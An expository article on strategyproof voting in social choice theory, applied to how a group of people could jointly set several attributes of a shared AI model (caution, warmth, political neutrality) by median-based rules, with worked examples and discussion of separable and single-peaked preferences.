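# Strategyproof voting on several attributes of AI behavior at once

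## Several people, one assistant, several attributes

Strategyproof voting is a subject in social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. A voting rule is strategyproof if no one can get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Economists and political theorists developed the idea for elections and public spending. It also applies to AI systems, because many people often share one system and disagree about how it should behave. Some want an assistant that declines anything doubtful, while others want it to answer and let them judge. Caution is thus an attribute of AI behavior, which a developer can set higher or lower, or turn on or off. Warmth of tone and political neutrality are other attributes. People who share an assistant all get the same one, so they have to settle all of its attributes.

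AI companies have begun to ask the public about these questions. In the survey behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to prompts where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion. OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and changed parts of it as a result. The company doubts that one set of behaviors will ever suit everyone, which is partly why it offers personalization. But it also regards defaults as powerful, and a default is one choice for everybody. OpenAI's staff decided which changes to adopt. A group that wanted to decide directly from its members' reports would need a rule for turning them into a decision, and whether people report honestly depends a good deal on that rule.

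Ordinary training already uses something like a voting rule, though hardly anyone chose it as one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the assistant to give answers that this second model scores highly. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that when raters disagree, this process merges their preferences implicitly and in a way that is hard to inspect. They also warn that raters may answer insincerely if doing so gets them more of what they want.

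### Three people and a scale from 0 to 10

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share an assistant and must choose its caution and warmth, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A person's ideal point is the combination of attribute levels they like best, written as (caution, warmth). Ana's ideal point is (5,5), Ben's is (2,8) and Chloe's is (9,9).

For caution alone, an obvious compromise is the average. If all three report honestly, the mean of 5, 2 and 9 is 5.33, which is far too cautious for Ben, who wants 2. By reporting 0, he lowers the mean to 4.67. A report of −8 would bring it to exactly 2, but the scale stops at 0, so 0 is his best report. Chloe has the same incentive to exaggerate, but upward. Here are the mean and the median (the middle report) for several sets of reports.

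| Reports on caution | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 5 | 2 | 9 | 5.33 | 5 |
| Ben exaggerates | 5 | 0 | 9 | 4.67 | 5 |
| Chloe exaggerates | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5.67 | 5 |
| Ben and Chloe exaggerate | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben reports 7 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

When Ben and Chloe both exaggerate about caution, their exaggerations largely cancel out, but only by luck. On warmth, the honest reports are 5, 8 and 9, with a mean of 7.33. Ana finds this too warm and reports 0. Ben and Chloe then find the result too cold, and both report 10. The mean is now 6.67, and none of the three can improve on it by changing their own report. A developer who took the reports at face value would conclude that one person wants no warmth and two want as much as possible, though no one holds either view.

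With the median, no one can gain by misreporting. If everyone reports honestly, the median caution level is 5. Ben, who wants 2, can report anything from 0 to 5 without changing the median, and reporting more than 5 would raise it further from 2. Chloe wants a level above 5, but she can only lower the median, by reporting less than 5. Ana already has her ideal level. Whatever the numbers, a false report can only leave the median unchanged or move it further from that person's ideal level.

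Conitzer and colleagues give a version of this for AI feedback. An evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to rate it 6. If the developer averages the ratings, reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the result from 5 to 4, closer to the evaluator's true rating. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 either way. They add the condition that the evaluator's only goal must be to move the result closer to their true rating.

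### What strategyproofness asks for

Because the definition requires honesty to be the best policy "whatever the others report", Ben does not have to guess what Ana and Chloe will do to know that he should report honestly. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) stress in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that honesty remains the best policy even if people's beliefs about one another are wrong or mutually inconsistent. Strategyproofness also gives the designer some assurance that the decision depends on people's real preferences as intended.

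Conitzer and Walsh list several harms of strategic voting in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. An option that nearly everyone likes can lose because people expect it to lose, and afterwards no one can tell how popular it was. Well-informed voters get more out of their votes than badly informed ones. Working out how to manipulate the vote also takes effort that people could have spent on something else. In the warmth example, the reports 0, 10 and 10 conceal the three people's actual preferences.

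Strategyproofness by itself is easy to achieve. A rule that sets caution to 6 no matter what anyone reports is strategyproof, because no report has any effect. We can exclude such rules by requiring unanimity, which means that if everyone has the same ideal point, the rule picks it. A rule that always picks Chloe's ideal point is unanimous, and it is also strategyproof because Chloe has no reason to lie and the others have no influence. A rule is dictatorial if it always picks the ideal point of one fixed person. It is hard to find a rule that is strategyproof and unanimous but not dictatorial.

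### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

For a long time theorists suspected that no reasonable voting system could prevent strategic voting altogether. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved it for all significant systems in which chance plays no part, and Mark Satterthwaite reached the same conclusion independently in 1975. The theorem concerns rules that use no chance and always return a single outcome. It has two conditions:

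1. At least three different outcomes can win, each under some set of reports.
2. Preferences are unrestricted: each person may hold, and report, any ranking of the outcomes.

Under these conditions, every rule is either dictatorial or open to manipulation by someone in some situation. (If some outcomes can never win, "dictatorial" means that one fixed person always gets their favorite among those that can.) Barberà's *Strategy-proof rules for the choice of multiattribute alternatives* states the first condition in the same way, by counting the outcomes that the rule can produce. Conitzer and Walsh instead count the alternatives on the ballot and add a third possibility, that some alternative never wins. This small difference explains why two statements of the theorem may not look alike.

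Three outcomes is the right threshold because, with only two, a simple majority vote among an odd number of people is strategyproof. Voting for the outcome one likes less can only help that outcome win.

Asking for scores or free-form comments instead of rankings does not avoid the theorem. Gibbard derived it from a more general result about games in which people may choose from any set of actions, not only rankings. In any nontrivial game of this kind, there are preferences for which some player has no action that is best whatever the others do. Lotteries help only a little. Conitzer and Walsh report a later theorem of Gibbard's that, with unrestricted preferences, any strategyproof rule using lotteries amounts to a random draw among rules under which only one person's report counts and rules under which only two outcomes can win. Payments can help in some settings, as Jennings and colleagues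 note, but ordinary voting does not involve them.

That leaves the second condition. Moreno and Walker observe that the original theorem lets participants claim any ranking of a finite set of alternatives. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a rule could do better when the alternatives have a natural structure, such as an order from low to high, and people's preferences are consistent with it. Levels of caution have such an order.

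### Single-peaked preferences and Moulin's result

A person's preferences on one attribute are single-peaked if there is one best level, the peak, and every step away from it in either direction is worse for that person. Chloe's peak for caution is 9, so she prefers 8 to 6 and 6 to 1. Someone with single-peaked preferences can rank two levels on opposite sides of the peak in either order, so Ana, whose peak is 5, may prefer 8 to 4 or 4 to 8.

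Assuming that preferences are single-peaked rules out most possible rankings. If the scale has only the eleven whole-number levels, there are 39,916,800 ways to rank them without ties, and 1,024 of these are single-peaked. The worst level must be one end of the scale, the next worst must be one end of what remains, and so on, which makes ten choices between two ends, or 2^10 rankings. Most of the excluded rankings look arbitrary, such as one that puts caution 5 first, 1 second and 4 last.

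Some preferences that are not single-peaked do make sense, however, and with them the median can be manipulated. Ben might still like caution 2 best but prefer 9 to 5, because he finds a half-cautious assistant unpredictable. If he reports honestly, the median is 5. If he reports 9, the reports are 5, 9 and 9, and the median is 9, which he prefers. The median is therefore strategyproof for people with single-peaked preferences but not for people in general. The organizers cannot solve this by rejecting every ballot that is not single-peaked because, as Conitzer and Walsh remark, that would force some people to misreport.

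When they do, and the number of voters is odd, the median peak wins a majority vote against any other level, as the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948. In the example, Ana and Ben prefer 5 to anything higher, and Ana and Chloe prefer 5 to anything lower.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, went further and identified all the strategyproof rules for one attribute when preferences are single-peaked and the rule uses only the reported peaks. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, gives the exact statements. A rule that treats all *n* people alike is strategyproof precisely when it takes the median of their *n* peaks and *n* + 1 numbers fixed in advance, which later authors call phantom votes. With three people there are four phantoms. Two at 0 and two at 10 give the ordinary median, and four at 6 give the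 useless rule that always returns 6. If the rule must also be efficient, meaning that it never picks a level when everyone prefers some other level, *n* − 1 phantoms suffice. In the example, that leaves two. If both are at 0, the lowest peak wins and caution is 2; if both are at 10, the highest wins and caution is 9; if they are at 3 and 4, caution is 4. A group can therefore choose how far to lean toward or away from caution without giving anyone a reason to lie. Rules that treat people differently need more numbers, one for each subset of the group. These rules include dictatorship.

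Moulin assumed that the rule depends only on peaks. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, showed that one can assume unanimity instead and derive the rest. They also named the property that makes these rules work. A rule is *uncompromising* if a person whose peak lies above the outcome cannot change the outcome by reporting any other level at or above it, and likewise below. Because the outcome does not shift toward a more extreme report, a person gains nothing by exaggerating.

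### From one attribute to several

Ana, Ben and Chloe have to choose a level of warmth as well as a level of caution. If the developer can combine any level of one with any level of the other, the possible outcomes form a product space, which Barberà calls a box. Eleven levels of caution and eleven of warmth make 121 outcomes. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies, so without some restriction on preferences, any strategyproof rule that can select three or more of these outcomes makes one of the three people a dictator.

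They could take the median on each attribute separately, which gives (5,8). But the argument for the median relied on facts about a single scale. On one scale, the levels on the way to Ben's peak are the ones in between. With two scales, it is less obvious what single-peaked should mean. We can't tell from Ben's ideal point (2,8) whether he would prefer (5,8), with the right warmth and too much caution, or (2,5), with the right caution and too little warmth. He might even want a different level of caution in a warm assistant than in a cool one, so "Ben's best level of caution" would have no fixed meaning. The developer may also be unable to build some of the 121 combinations. Border and Jordan wrote their paper largely to extend Moulin's result to several dimensions. They asked whether the escape that works for one attribute still works for several, which is the problem Ana, Ben and Chloe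 face.

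## Rules that decide each attribute by a median

The coordinate-wise median takes the median report on each attribute separately. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the median for caution is 5, as before. Their reports on warmth are 5, 8 and 9, so the median is 8, and the developer builds the assistant at (5,8).

Nobody reported (5,8) as their ideal point. Ana gets her level of caution and Ben gets his level of warmth. Chloe gets neither, but her report still affects the result. If she had reported (0,0), the medians would have been 2 and 5, and the assistant would have been less cautious and less warm. It is normal for the result to be nobody's ideal point, because different people can be in the middle on different attributes. Sometimes everyone would even prefer some other combination.

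With an even number of people, there are two middle reports. These are usually averaged, but averaging lets people gain by exaggerating, as they can with the mean. If only Ana and Ben vote on caution, the average of 5 and 2 is 3.5, and Ben can lower it to 2.5 by reporting 0. Barberà gives a rule for two people that avoids this by taking the median of their votes and a level chosen in advance. If the developer chooses 4, the result is 4. If both Ana and Ben wanted more than 4, the result would be the lower of their two votes. The level chosen in advance is thus a default. The result differs from it only when both people want to move in the same direction, and then only by as much as the more reluctant of them wants.

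### Winning coalitions

The median belongs to a large family of rules called generalized median voter schemes. Each rule in the family is defined by a list of the winning coalitions for every level of every attribute. A winning coalition for caution 6, for example, is a group that can push caution to at least 6 if all its members want that. On each attribute, the outcome is the highest level *z* such that the people whose ideal level is at least *z* form a winning coalition for *z*.

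When the rule is the ordinary median of three people's votes, any two of them form a winning coalition for every level.

| Level of caution | People whose ideal level is at least that high | Winning coalition? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Ana, Ben, Chloe | yes |
| 3 to 5 | Ana, Chloe | yes |
| 6 to 9 | Chloe | no |
| 10 | nobody | no |

The highest level with enough support is 5, which is the median.

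The lists of winning coalitions cannot be arbitrary. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof voting on Compact Ranges*, set these conditions:

1. If a group wins for some level, every larger group that contains it also wins for that level.
2. If a group wins for some level, it also wins for every lower level of the same attribute.
3. Every level above the lowest has at least one winning coalition, and the empty group is never one. At the lowest level, any group wins.

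They add a technical condition for continuous scales, which guarantees that a highest level with enough support exists. With eleven whole-number levels, such a level always exists.

Without the conditions, a voter can gain by misreporting. Suppose that Ana can push caution to 6 on her own, but not if Ben joins her. If Ben also wants 6, he should report a lower level so that Ana can push caution to 6 alone. Or suppose that pushing caution to any level up to 8 takes two people, but pushing it to 9 takes only one. Let Chloe's ideal level be 8 in this example. If she reports 8, caution is 5, because nobody else wants more than 5. If she reports 9, caution is 9, which is one step from her ideal level instead of three.

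The winning coalitions also determine which groups can cap an attribute. Barberà and colleagues show that a group can keep the outcome at or below a level exactly when it shares a member with every coalition that could push it higher. Under the median, any two of the three people can do this, because any two pairs drawn from three people overlap.

Raising and lowering an attribute need not be equally hard. Suppose the three prefer too much caution to too little, so they let any one person raise it. Chloe alone is then a winning coalition for every level up to 9, so caution is 9. Ana and Ben cannot lower it together, because a coalition that lowers caution must share a member with every coalition that can raise it. Each person can raise it alone, so lowering it takes all three. If Chloe changed her mind and reported 4, caution would fall only to 5, the level Ana reported. The rule picks the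 highest report, and still nobody gains by misreporting. Chloe already has the level she wants. Ana and Ben could change the outcome only by reporting 10, which would make it worse for them.

The three can keep the ordinary median for warmth, because the coalitions for one attribute don't restrict those for another. The assistant would then be at (9,8).

### Thresholds, phantoms and weights

In both examples, a group wins if it is large enough, and the required size is the same at every level. Barberà and colleagues call this voting by quota. With three people, a quota of one gives the highest report, two gives the median and three gives the lowest. With 99 people, a quota of 50 gives the median and a quota of 25 gives the 25th highest report. The family therefore includes all order statistics (the highest report, the second highest and so on).

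The quota can also rise with the level, and phantom votes are one way to arrange this. In the earlier example, caution came out at 4 with phantoms at 3 and 4. Three people and two phantoms make five votes, so a level needs three votes at or above it. Both phantoms count toward every level up to 3, so those levels need only one real person's vote. Only one phantom counts toward level 4, so that level needs two people's votes. No phantom counts toward levels from 5 up, so they need all three. Ana and Chloe both want at least 4, but Ben wants less than 5, so caution is 4.

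Two phantoms can be placed on an eleven-level scale in 66 ways. Each placement gives a different rule for three people that treats them alike and respects unanimity. A group that picks one such rule for caution and one for warmth has 66 × 66, or 4,356, combinations to choose from.

The rule does not have to treat people equally. Barberà gives an example with three people in which any increase needs the support of two particular members. If Ana and Ben are those two members for warmth, warmth is 5, the lower of their two levels, whatever Chloe reports. In the extreme case, the winning coalitions are exactly the groups that contain Chloe, which makes her a dictator on that attribute.

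Barberà and colleagues also construct a rule that lets one person choose the level of an attribute within limits. Suppose Ana may set caution anywhere from 3 to 7, but moving it outside that range requires all three people to agree. She reports 5 and gets it. If she reported 10, caution would stop at 7, because Ben does not want 8. If she reported 0, it would stop at 3, because Chloe wants more. An organization could use a rule like this to let one team adjust an assistant within bounds.

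For unequal voters, Border and Jordan give a formula that covers every case on one attribute. For each group *S*, let *c*(*S*) be the highest level for which *S* is a winning coalition. Then

outcome = the maximum, over all groups *S*, of min(*c*(*S*), the lowest ideal level in *S*).

The expression in parentheses is the level that *S* can secure by itself, which is the lower of the limit *c*(*S*) that the rule sets for the group and the lowest level any member wants. Under the median, *c*(*S*) is 10 for any group of two or three and 0 for one person alone. On caution, Ana and Chloe can secure 5, and every other group of two or three includes Ben and can secure only 2, so the maximum is 5. With three people there are eight groups, counting the empty one. Unanimity sets *c* to 0 for the empty group and 10 for the full group, which leaves six numbers to choose.

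The number *c*(*S*) is the outcome when everyone in *S* reports 10 and everyone else reports 0. Jennings and colleagues explain that these outcomes completely determine a strategyproof rule on one attribute. A developer can therefore specify or check a rule for three people with eight questions, such as "What should happen if Ana wants maximum caution and the others want none?" The answers must not go down when more people want the maximum.

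Weighted voting also belongs to this family. Border and Jordan describe one such rule, which the Iranian Consortium, a group of Western companies that produced Iran's oil, adopted in 1954 to set the country's total annual output. Each company voted for a level of output, with a weight equal to its fixed share of the total. The consortium then chose the highest output that companies holding at least 70 percent of the shares had voted to meet or exceed.

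Companies with 70 percent between them could raise output, and companies with more than 30 percent between them could hold it down. British Petroleum had 40 percent, so output could never exceed the level it voted for. The four American companies that also owned Aramco, the Saudi producer, had 8 percent each, so they could also cap output if they voted together.

Border and Jordan cite the consortium for the form of its rule and give no evidence on how honestly its members voted. The theory predicts honest votes only from a company with single-peaked preferences about total output and no other stake in the vote. A company worried about what its vote would reveal to the Iranian government might have had reason to misreport its preferences even under this rule.

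### Attributes that are on or off

Some attributes have only two levels, such as whether an assistant makes jokes. In *Voting by Committees*, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) studied groups choosing a subset of a list of objects. Barberà gives the example of a club choosing new members from a list of candidates. In voting by committees, each object has its own family of winning coalitions, and the group chooses an object if one of those coalitions supports it. Adding supporters to a winning coalition never makes it lose. In the terms used above, "off" is level 0, "on" is level 1, and an attribute's winning coalitions are the groups of voters that can set it to 1.

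Suppose the three people also have to decide whether their assistant makes jokes, swears, and adds warnings to medical answers. Ana wants only jokes. Ben wants jokes and swearing, and Chloe wants swearing and warnings. They have agreed that jokes need two votes, swearing needs all three, and warnings need one.

| Attribute | Votes needed | In favor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 2 | Ana, Ben | on |
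| Swearing | 3 | Ben, Chloe | off |
| Medical warnings | 1 | Chloe | on |

They get an assistant that jokes and warns but does not swear, which again is nobody's ideal point. Each person answered three yes/no questions, which covered eight possible assistants. With ten such attributes, ten questions would cover 1,024.

If an attribute has only two levels, anyone who prefers one to the other has single-peaked preferences on it. If their preference about jokes also stays the same whether or not the assistant swears, and likewise for the other attributes, they should vote honestly on each one, for the same reason as in a majority vote between two outcomes.

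### Why nobody gains by misreporting

The same reasoning extends to attributes with many levels. A generalized median voter scheme is strategyproof if preferences are separable and single-peaked on each attribute, and the developer can build every combination of levels. Preferences are separable when a person's ranking of the levels of one attribute never depends on the levels of the others. Border and Jordan treat the result as an immediate consequence of separability, and it follows quickly once we know how one person can affect one attribute.

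Suppose the other people's reports are fixed, whatever they are, and consider Chloe's report on caution. At low levels, the others who report at least that level already form a winning coalition, so Chloe's report makes no difference. Let *a* be the highest such level. Above *a*, there may be levels at which the others form a winning coalition only if Chloe joins them. Let *b* be the highest of these, or let *b* equal *a* if there are none. Above *b*, even Chloe's support is not enough.

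The conditions on coalitions force the levels into this order. As the level rises, fewer of the others support it. If a group wins for some level, every larger group that contains it also wins for that level, and the group itself wins for every lower level. So if the others can reach some level without Chloe, they can reach every lower level without her, and the same holds for the levels they can reach with her.

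It follows that Chloe's report has a simple effect:

- If she reports less than *a*, caution is *a*.
- If she reports a level from *a* to *b*, caution is the level she reports.
- If she reports more than *b*, caution is *b*.

The level of caution is the median of *a*, *b* and Chloe's report. When Ana reports 5 and Ben reports 2, the ordinary median gives *a* = 2 and *b* = 5, so Chloe can get any level of caution from 2 to 5 and no other.

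As her report rises from 0 to 10, caution stays at 2 until her report reaches 2, follows her report up to 5, and then stays at 5. Border and Jordan prove that, on a single attribute with an unlimited scale, an uncompromising rule that is differentiable everywhere, and so has no such abrupt changes, either ignores all the reports or is dictatorial.

Chloe's preferences on caution are single-peaked, so the best level for her between *a* and *b* is her ideal level if it lies in that range, and otherwise the end nearer to it. Weymark points out that this best level is always the median of *a*, *b* and her ideal level. She gets that median by reporting her ideal level honestly, so no other report can give her a better level of caution.

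The same holds for warmth. Reports on one attribute don't affect the other, so each person can choose any level of caution within one range and, independently, any level of warmth within another. These are the ranges under the coordinate-wise median when the other two people report honestly.

| Person | Ideal point | Caution within reach | Warmth within reach | Result of an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
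| Ana | (5,5) | 2 to 9 | 8 to 9 | (5,8) |
| Ben | (2,8) | 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 | (5,8) |
| Chloe | (9,9) | 2 to 5 | 5 to 8 | (5,8) |

It remains to show that the best reachable level of caution and the best reachable level of warmth make the best reachable combination. Suppose Chloe considers a misreport that would lead to (3,6). She prefers caution 5 to caution 3, and because her preferences are separable, she does so at every level of warmth. She therefore prefers (5,6) to (3,6). She also prefers warmth 8 to warmth 6 at every level of caution, so she prefers (5,8) to (5,6). Reporting honestly gives her (5,8), which she prefers to the (3,6) she would get from the misreport.

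The argument applies to any other combination she could obtain by voting differently. Replacing its levels one at a time with those she would get by voting honestly never makes her worse off. With ten attributes, this takes at most ten replacements. This holds for any person and any generalized median voter scheme, whether or not the others vote honestly, so the rule is strategyproof.

The assumption that every combination is feasible is easier to overlook. The votes set caution at 5 and warmth at 8, but nobody checks whether the developer can build an assistant with both. If the developer could not, they would have to replace (5,8) with another combination. Chloe's report on warmth might then affect caution as well, and she would no longer be choosing from two independent ranges.

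The proof does not need full separability, however. Every replacement moved an attribute toward Chloe's ideal level without passing it, so it is enough that she always regards such a move as an improvement. Preferences with this property are multidimensional single-peaked. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993) defined a version of single-peakedness for several dimensions in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees* and proved the converse for it, that every strategyproof rule that can produce every combination is a generalized median voter scheme.

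## What separable preferences are

Chloe can safely vote honestly on caution because she prefers caution 5 to caution 3 at every level of warmth. Separability extends this to every pair of levels. A person's preferences about caution and warmth are separable if, for any two levels of caution *c* and *c*′ and any two levels of warmth *w* and *w*′,

(*c*, *w*) is at least as good as (*c*′, *w*) exactly when (*c*, *w*′) is at least as good as (*c*′, *w*′),

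and if the same holds with the two attributes exchanged. When there are more attributes, *w* and *w*′ stand for complete settings of all the others.

We could check this for Chloe by asking her to rank the eleven levels of caution for an assistant with warmth 0, then for one with warmth 1, and so on up to warmth 10. If her preferences are separable, she gives the same ranking all eleven times, and she also ranks the levels of warmth the same way at every level of caution.

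Separability rules out most rankings. Suppose there are only two attributes, jokes and swearing, each on or off. The four possible assistants can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, but only 8 of those rankings are separable. In a separable ranking, the assistant that differs from the first in both attributes has to come last, and the other two can come in either order.

Separability doesn't restrict how much a person cares about each attribute. Ben, whose ideal point is (2,8), may care so much about caution that he would accept any level of warmth to bring caution one level closer to 2. His preferences are still separable as long as he ranks the levels of warmth the same way at every level of caution.

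Separable preferences need not be single-peaked either. Ben could like a caution level of 2 best and still prefer 9 to 5, as long as he did so at every level of warmth. In *Random mechanism design on multidimensional domains*, Chatterji and Zeng (2019) note that separable preferences are multidimensional single-peaked exactly when the ranking on each attribute is single-peaked.

### From distance to single-peakedness

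Theorists work with several classes of preferences, some wider than others. Strategyproofness is harder to achieve for a wider class, because the rule must give no voter with preferences in that class a reason to misreport.

The narrowest of these classes ranks combinations by their straight-line, or Euclidean, distance from the ideal point. Ben's dissatisfaction with an assistant at (*c*, *w*) is then

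(*c* − 2)² + (*w* − 8)².

Both (5,8) and (2,5) score 9, so he is indifferent between them. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2020), in *Monotonic Norms and Orthogonal Issues in Multidimensional Voting*, point out how restrictive this would be for a two-item budget. Both items would count equally, and overspending on one would be exactly as bad as underspending on it by the same amount.

Weighted quadratic loss lets one attribute count more than another. If caution matters more to Ben, his dissatisfaction might be 4(*c* − 2)² + (*w* − 8)². Then (5,8) scores 36 and (2,5) still scores 9, so he would much rather have a cool assistant than an overcautious one. But he still has to find caution 0 and caution 4 equally bad.

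The separable star-shaped preferences that Border and Jordan study do not require this symmetry. Preferences are star-shaped if moving in a straight line toward the ideal point always makes the outcome better. Ben can now dislike caution 4 more than caution 0, as long as he does so at every level of warmth.

Multidimensional single-peaked preferences are a broader class. Ben must prefer (4,7) to (6,4), because moving from (6,4) to (4,7) brings both attributes closer to his ideal levels without passing them. He can rank (4,4) and (6,7) either way, because each is closer to his ideal level of one attribute and further from his ideal level of the other. Barberà and colleagues note that every separable star-shaped preference is multidimensional single-peaked, but not the reverse. The broader class adds the preferences in which the attributes interact without changing the person's ideal levels.

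### Ideal levels that stay put and ideal levels that move

Ana's ideal point is (5,5). Suppose she gives an assistant one penalty point for each level its caution is above or below 5, and one for each level its warmth is above or below 5. If one attribute is too high and the other too low, she adds half a point for each level of the smaller error. These are her penalties for nine assistants.

| Warmth | Caution 3 | Caution 5 | Caution 7 |
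|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Caution 5 has the lowest penalty in every row, so Ana's ideal level of caution does not depend on warmth. Her preferences are still not separable, because her ranking of the other caution levels does depend on warmth. She prefers caution 3 to caution 7 when the assistant is too cold, perhaps because she finds cold refusals especially unpleasant, but she prefers 7 to 3 when it is too warm.

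Ana's preferences are still multidimensional single-peaked, because moving caution or warmth one level closer to 5 removes at least one penalty point. If the developer can build every combination, she has no reason to misreport under the coordinate-wise median.

Gershkov and colleagues give a similar example in which only the larger error counts if both go in the same direction, but errors in opposite directions add up. They consider people who rank outcomes by a norm, a general measure of distance. Such preferences are separable exactly when the distance depends only on the size of each error, not its direction. They are multidimensional single-peaked, in a version that allows ties, exactly when making an error larger in the same direction never brings the outcome closer to the ideal point.

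Now suppose instead that Ana wants a warmer assistant to be more cautious, because people are more likely to trust it. Her dissatisfaction is

(*c* − 5)² + (*w* − 5)² − (*c* − 5)(*w* − 5).

Her ideal point is still (5,5), but her best level of caution is now 5 + (*w* − 5)/2. At warmth 9, her best level of caution is 7, which scores 12, while caution 5 scores 16 (lower is better). Lowering caution from 7 to 5 would therefore make the assistant worse for her, even though 5 is the level in her ideal point. That cannot happen with multidimensional single-peaked preferences, so hers are not in that class. An honest report of 5 may no longer be her best vote.

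This second version of Ana's preferences is still star-shaped, because moving both attributes in a straight line toward (5,5) always helps. The product term in the formula is why moving caution alone toward 5 may not help. Border and Jordan note that quadratic preferences are separable only if every such term is zero.

The economists Michel Le Breton and John Weymark introduced top-separable preferences. As Chatterji and Zeng explain, if two outcomes differ in only one attribute and one of them has the person's ideal level of that attribute, the person prefers that one. The ideal level must therefore stay the same whatever the other attributes are, but the ranking of the remaining levels can change freely. Ana's first set of preferences is top-separable and her second is not. All multidimensional single-peaked preferences are top-separable, and so are all separable preferences without ties.

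If every attribute is only on or off, top-separable and separable preferences are the same, because only one level is left after the favorite. An interaction like the one in the table is then impossible, because if swearing changes how Ana ranks jokes on and jokes off, it also changes which of the two she wants.

*Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models* (Chatterji and Zeng, 2023) defines a class of preferences, called multidimensional hybrid, that lies between multidimensional single-peaked and top-separable preferences. Its example is choosing a station for a public facility on a railway that runs through a city. Outside the city, people prefer a station on the way to their own. Within the city, a metro connects all the stations, so people may rank them in any order.

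Each attribute likewise has two thresholds. The ideal level must still be best whatever the levels of the other attributes, and moving toward it must still help, except when the new level lies strictly between the thresholds. Suppose the thresholds for caution are 3 and 9, and Ben's ideal level is 2. He must prefer 3 to everything above it and 9 to 10, but he can rank the levels from 4 to 8 in any order and put 9 above any of them. His ranking of those levels can also change with warmth. The class shrinks to the multidimensional single-peaked preferences if the two thresholds of every attribute coincide, and grows to include all top-separable preferences if they lie at the ends of each scale.

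### Interaction, correlation and feasibility

A preference interaction occurs within one person's preferences, as when Ana's ranking of levels of caution depends on the level of warmth. Such an interaction is easy to confuse with a correlation across different people's ideal points.

Suppose five people's ideal levels of caution and warmth are (1,1), (3,3), (5,5), (7,7) and (9,9). You can predict how much warmth each person wants from how much caution they want. Yet all five may have separable preferences, meaning that a change in caution wouldn't change how much warmth any of them wants. In that case, the coordinate-wise median is (5,5) and nobody can gain by misreporting. The spread of the ideal points doesn't matter, because the proof of strategyproofness considers one person at a time and allows the others to report anything.

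A group's ideal points may also be uncorrelated even when everyone in it wants the assistant to be more cautious the warmer it is. A survey that asks only for ideal points therefore cannot show whether preferences are separable.

The spread of ideal points can still affect how good the outcome is. In *Voting on multiple issues*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019) study people with Euclidean preferences who vote by simple majority on each issue. They show that choosing carefully which issues to put on the ballot can improve the group's welfare.

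Feasibility depends on what the developer can build, not on what people want. Barberà and colleagues distinguish conceivable alternatives from feasible ones and start from preferences over all conceivable alternatives. Ana can prefer (2,9) to (9,2) even if no developer knows how to build either.

Budgets are a clear case where some combinations are impossible. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that divide a fixed sum among several uses. The shares must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another, even if nobody's preferences link the two. The paper points out that Border and Jordan's results do not carry over to this setting, because those results assume that every combination is available.

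People can use the same words to express a preference interaction and a limit on what is feasible. Someone who says "if you make it warmer, make it more cautious too" may want a warm assistant to be more cautious than a cool one, or may expect that training for warmth will reduce caution and want the developer to make up for it. To tell which they mean, we could ask how cautious they would want a warm assistant and a cool one to be if the developer could set caution exactly, regardless of warmth. If they want the same level for both, they have a belief about training rather than a preference interaction.

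### Caution, tone and political neutrality

The people in the following cases are invented, to show how the definitions apply.

A teacher wants political neutrality at 10 because her pupils' families disagree about politics. That reason applies equally to a friendly assistant and a curt one. A clinic manager wants caution at 8 because of a rule about medical advice that doesn't cover tone. Both could easily have separable preferences about these attributes.

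A journalist wants neutrality at 8, so that the assistant can occasionally state a well-supported conclusion. If he cannot have 8, his choice between 6 and 10 depends on tone. He prefers 10 if the assistant is warm, because he thinks a friendly voice persuades people too easily, and 6 if it is curt, because he would rather have frank opinions than bland ones. His preferences are not separable, but they can still be multidimensional single-peaked, since his ideal level is 8 whatever the tone.

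A father thinks his teenage son will confide in a warm assistant but not in a cold one, so he wants more caution as warmth increases. Because his best level of caution depends on the level of warmth, his preferences are not even top-separable. He may see no such link between neutrality and the other two attributes. Le Breton and Sen (1999), in *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability*, study preferences like these, which are separable only between groups of attributes, where the groups can differ from person to person.

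Some interactions between attributes are harmless. Suppose an assistant with caution 10 declines every political question. A user who otherwise wants as much neutrality as possible may not care how neutral that assistant is. This violates separability, because her strict preference at other levels of caution becomes indifference at 10, but her ranking never reverses. If that is the only interaction and her preferences are otherwise single-peaked, moving neutrality toward her ideal level never makes her worse off, and she still has no reason to misreport.

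Whether preferences are separable also depends on how the group defines the attributes. Suppose it votes on how much space a political answer gives to arguments from the left and how much to arguments from the right, each from 0 to 10. Ben wants 5 for each, but he cares most that they are equal. If the right gets 9, he wants more than 5 for the left, so his preferences are not separable. If the group votes instead on the total space and the difference between the two sides, he may want a total of 10 whatever the difference is, and a difference of 0 whatever the total is.

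Similarly, a legislature can vote on each program's budget separately, or it can vote first on the total and then on how to divide it. According to Gershkov and colleagues, the US Congress switched to the second method after a 1974 law.

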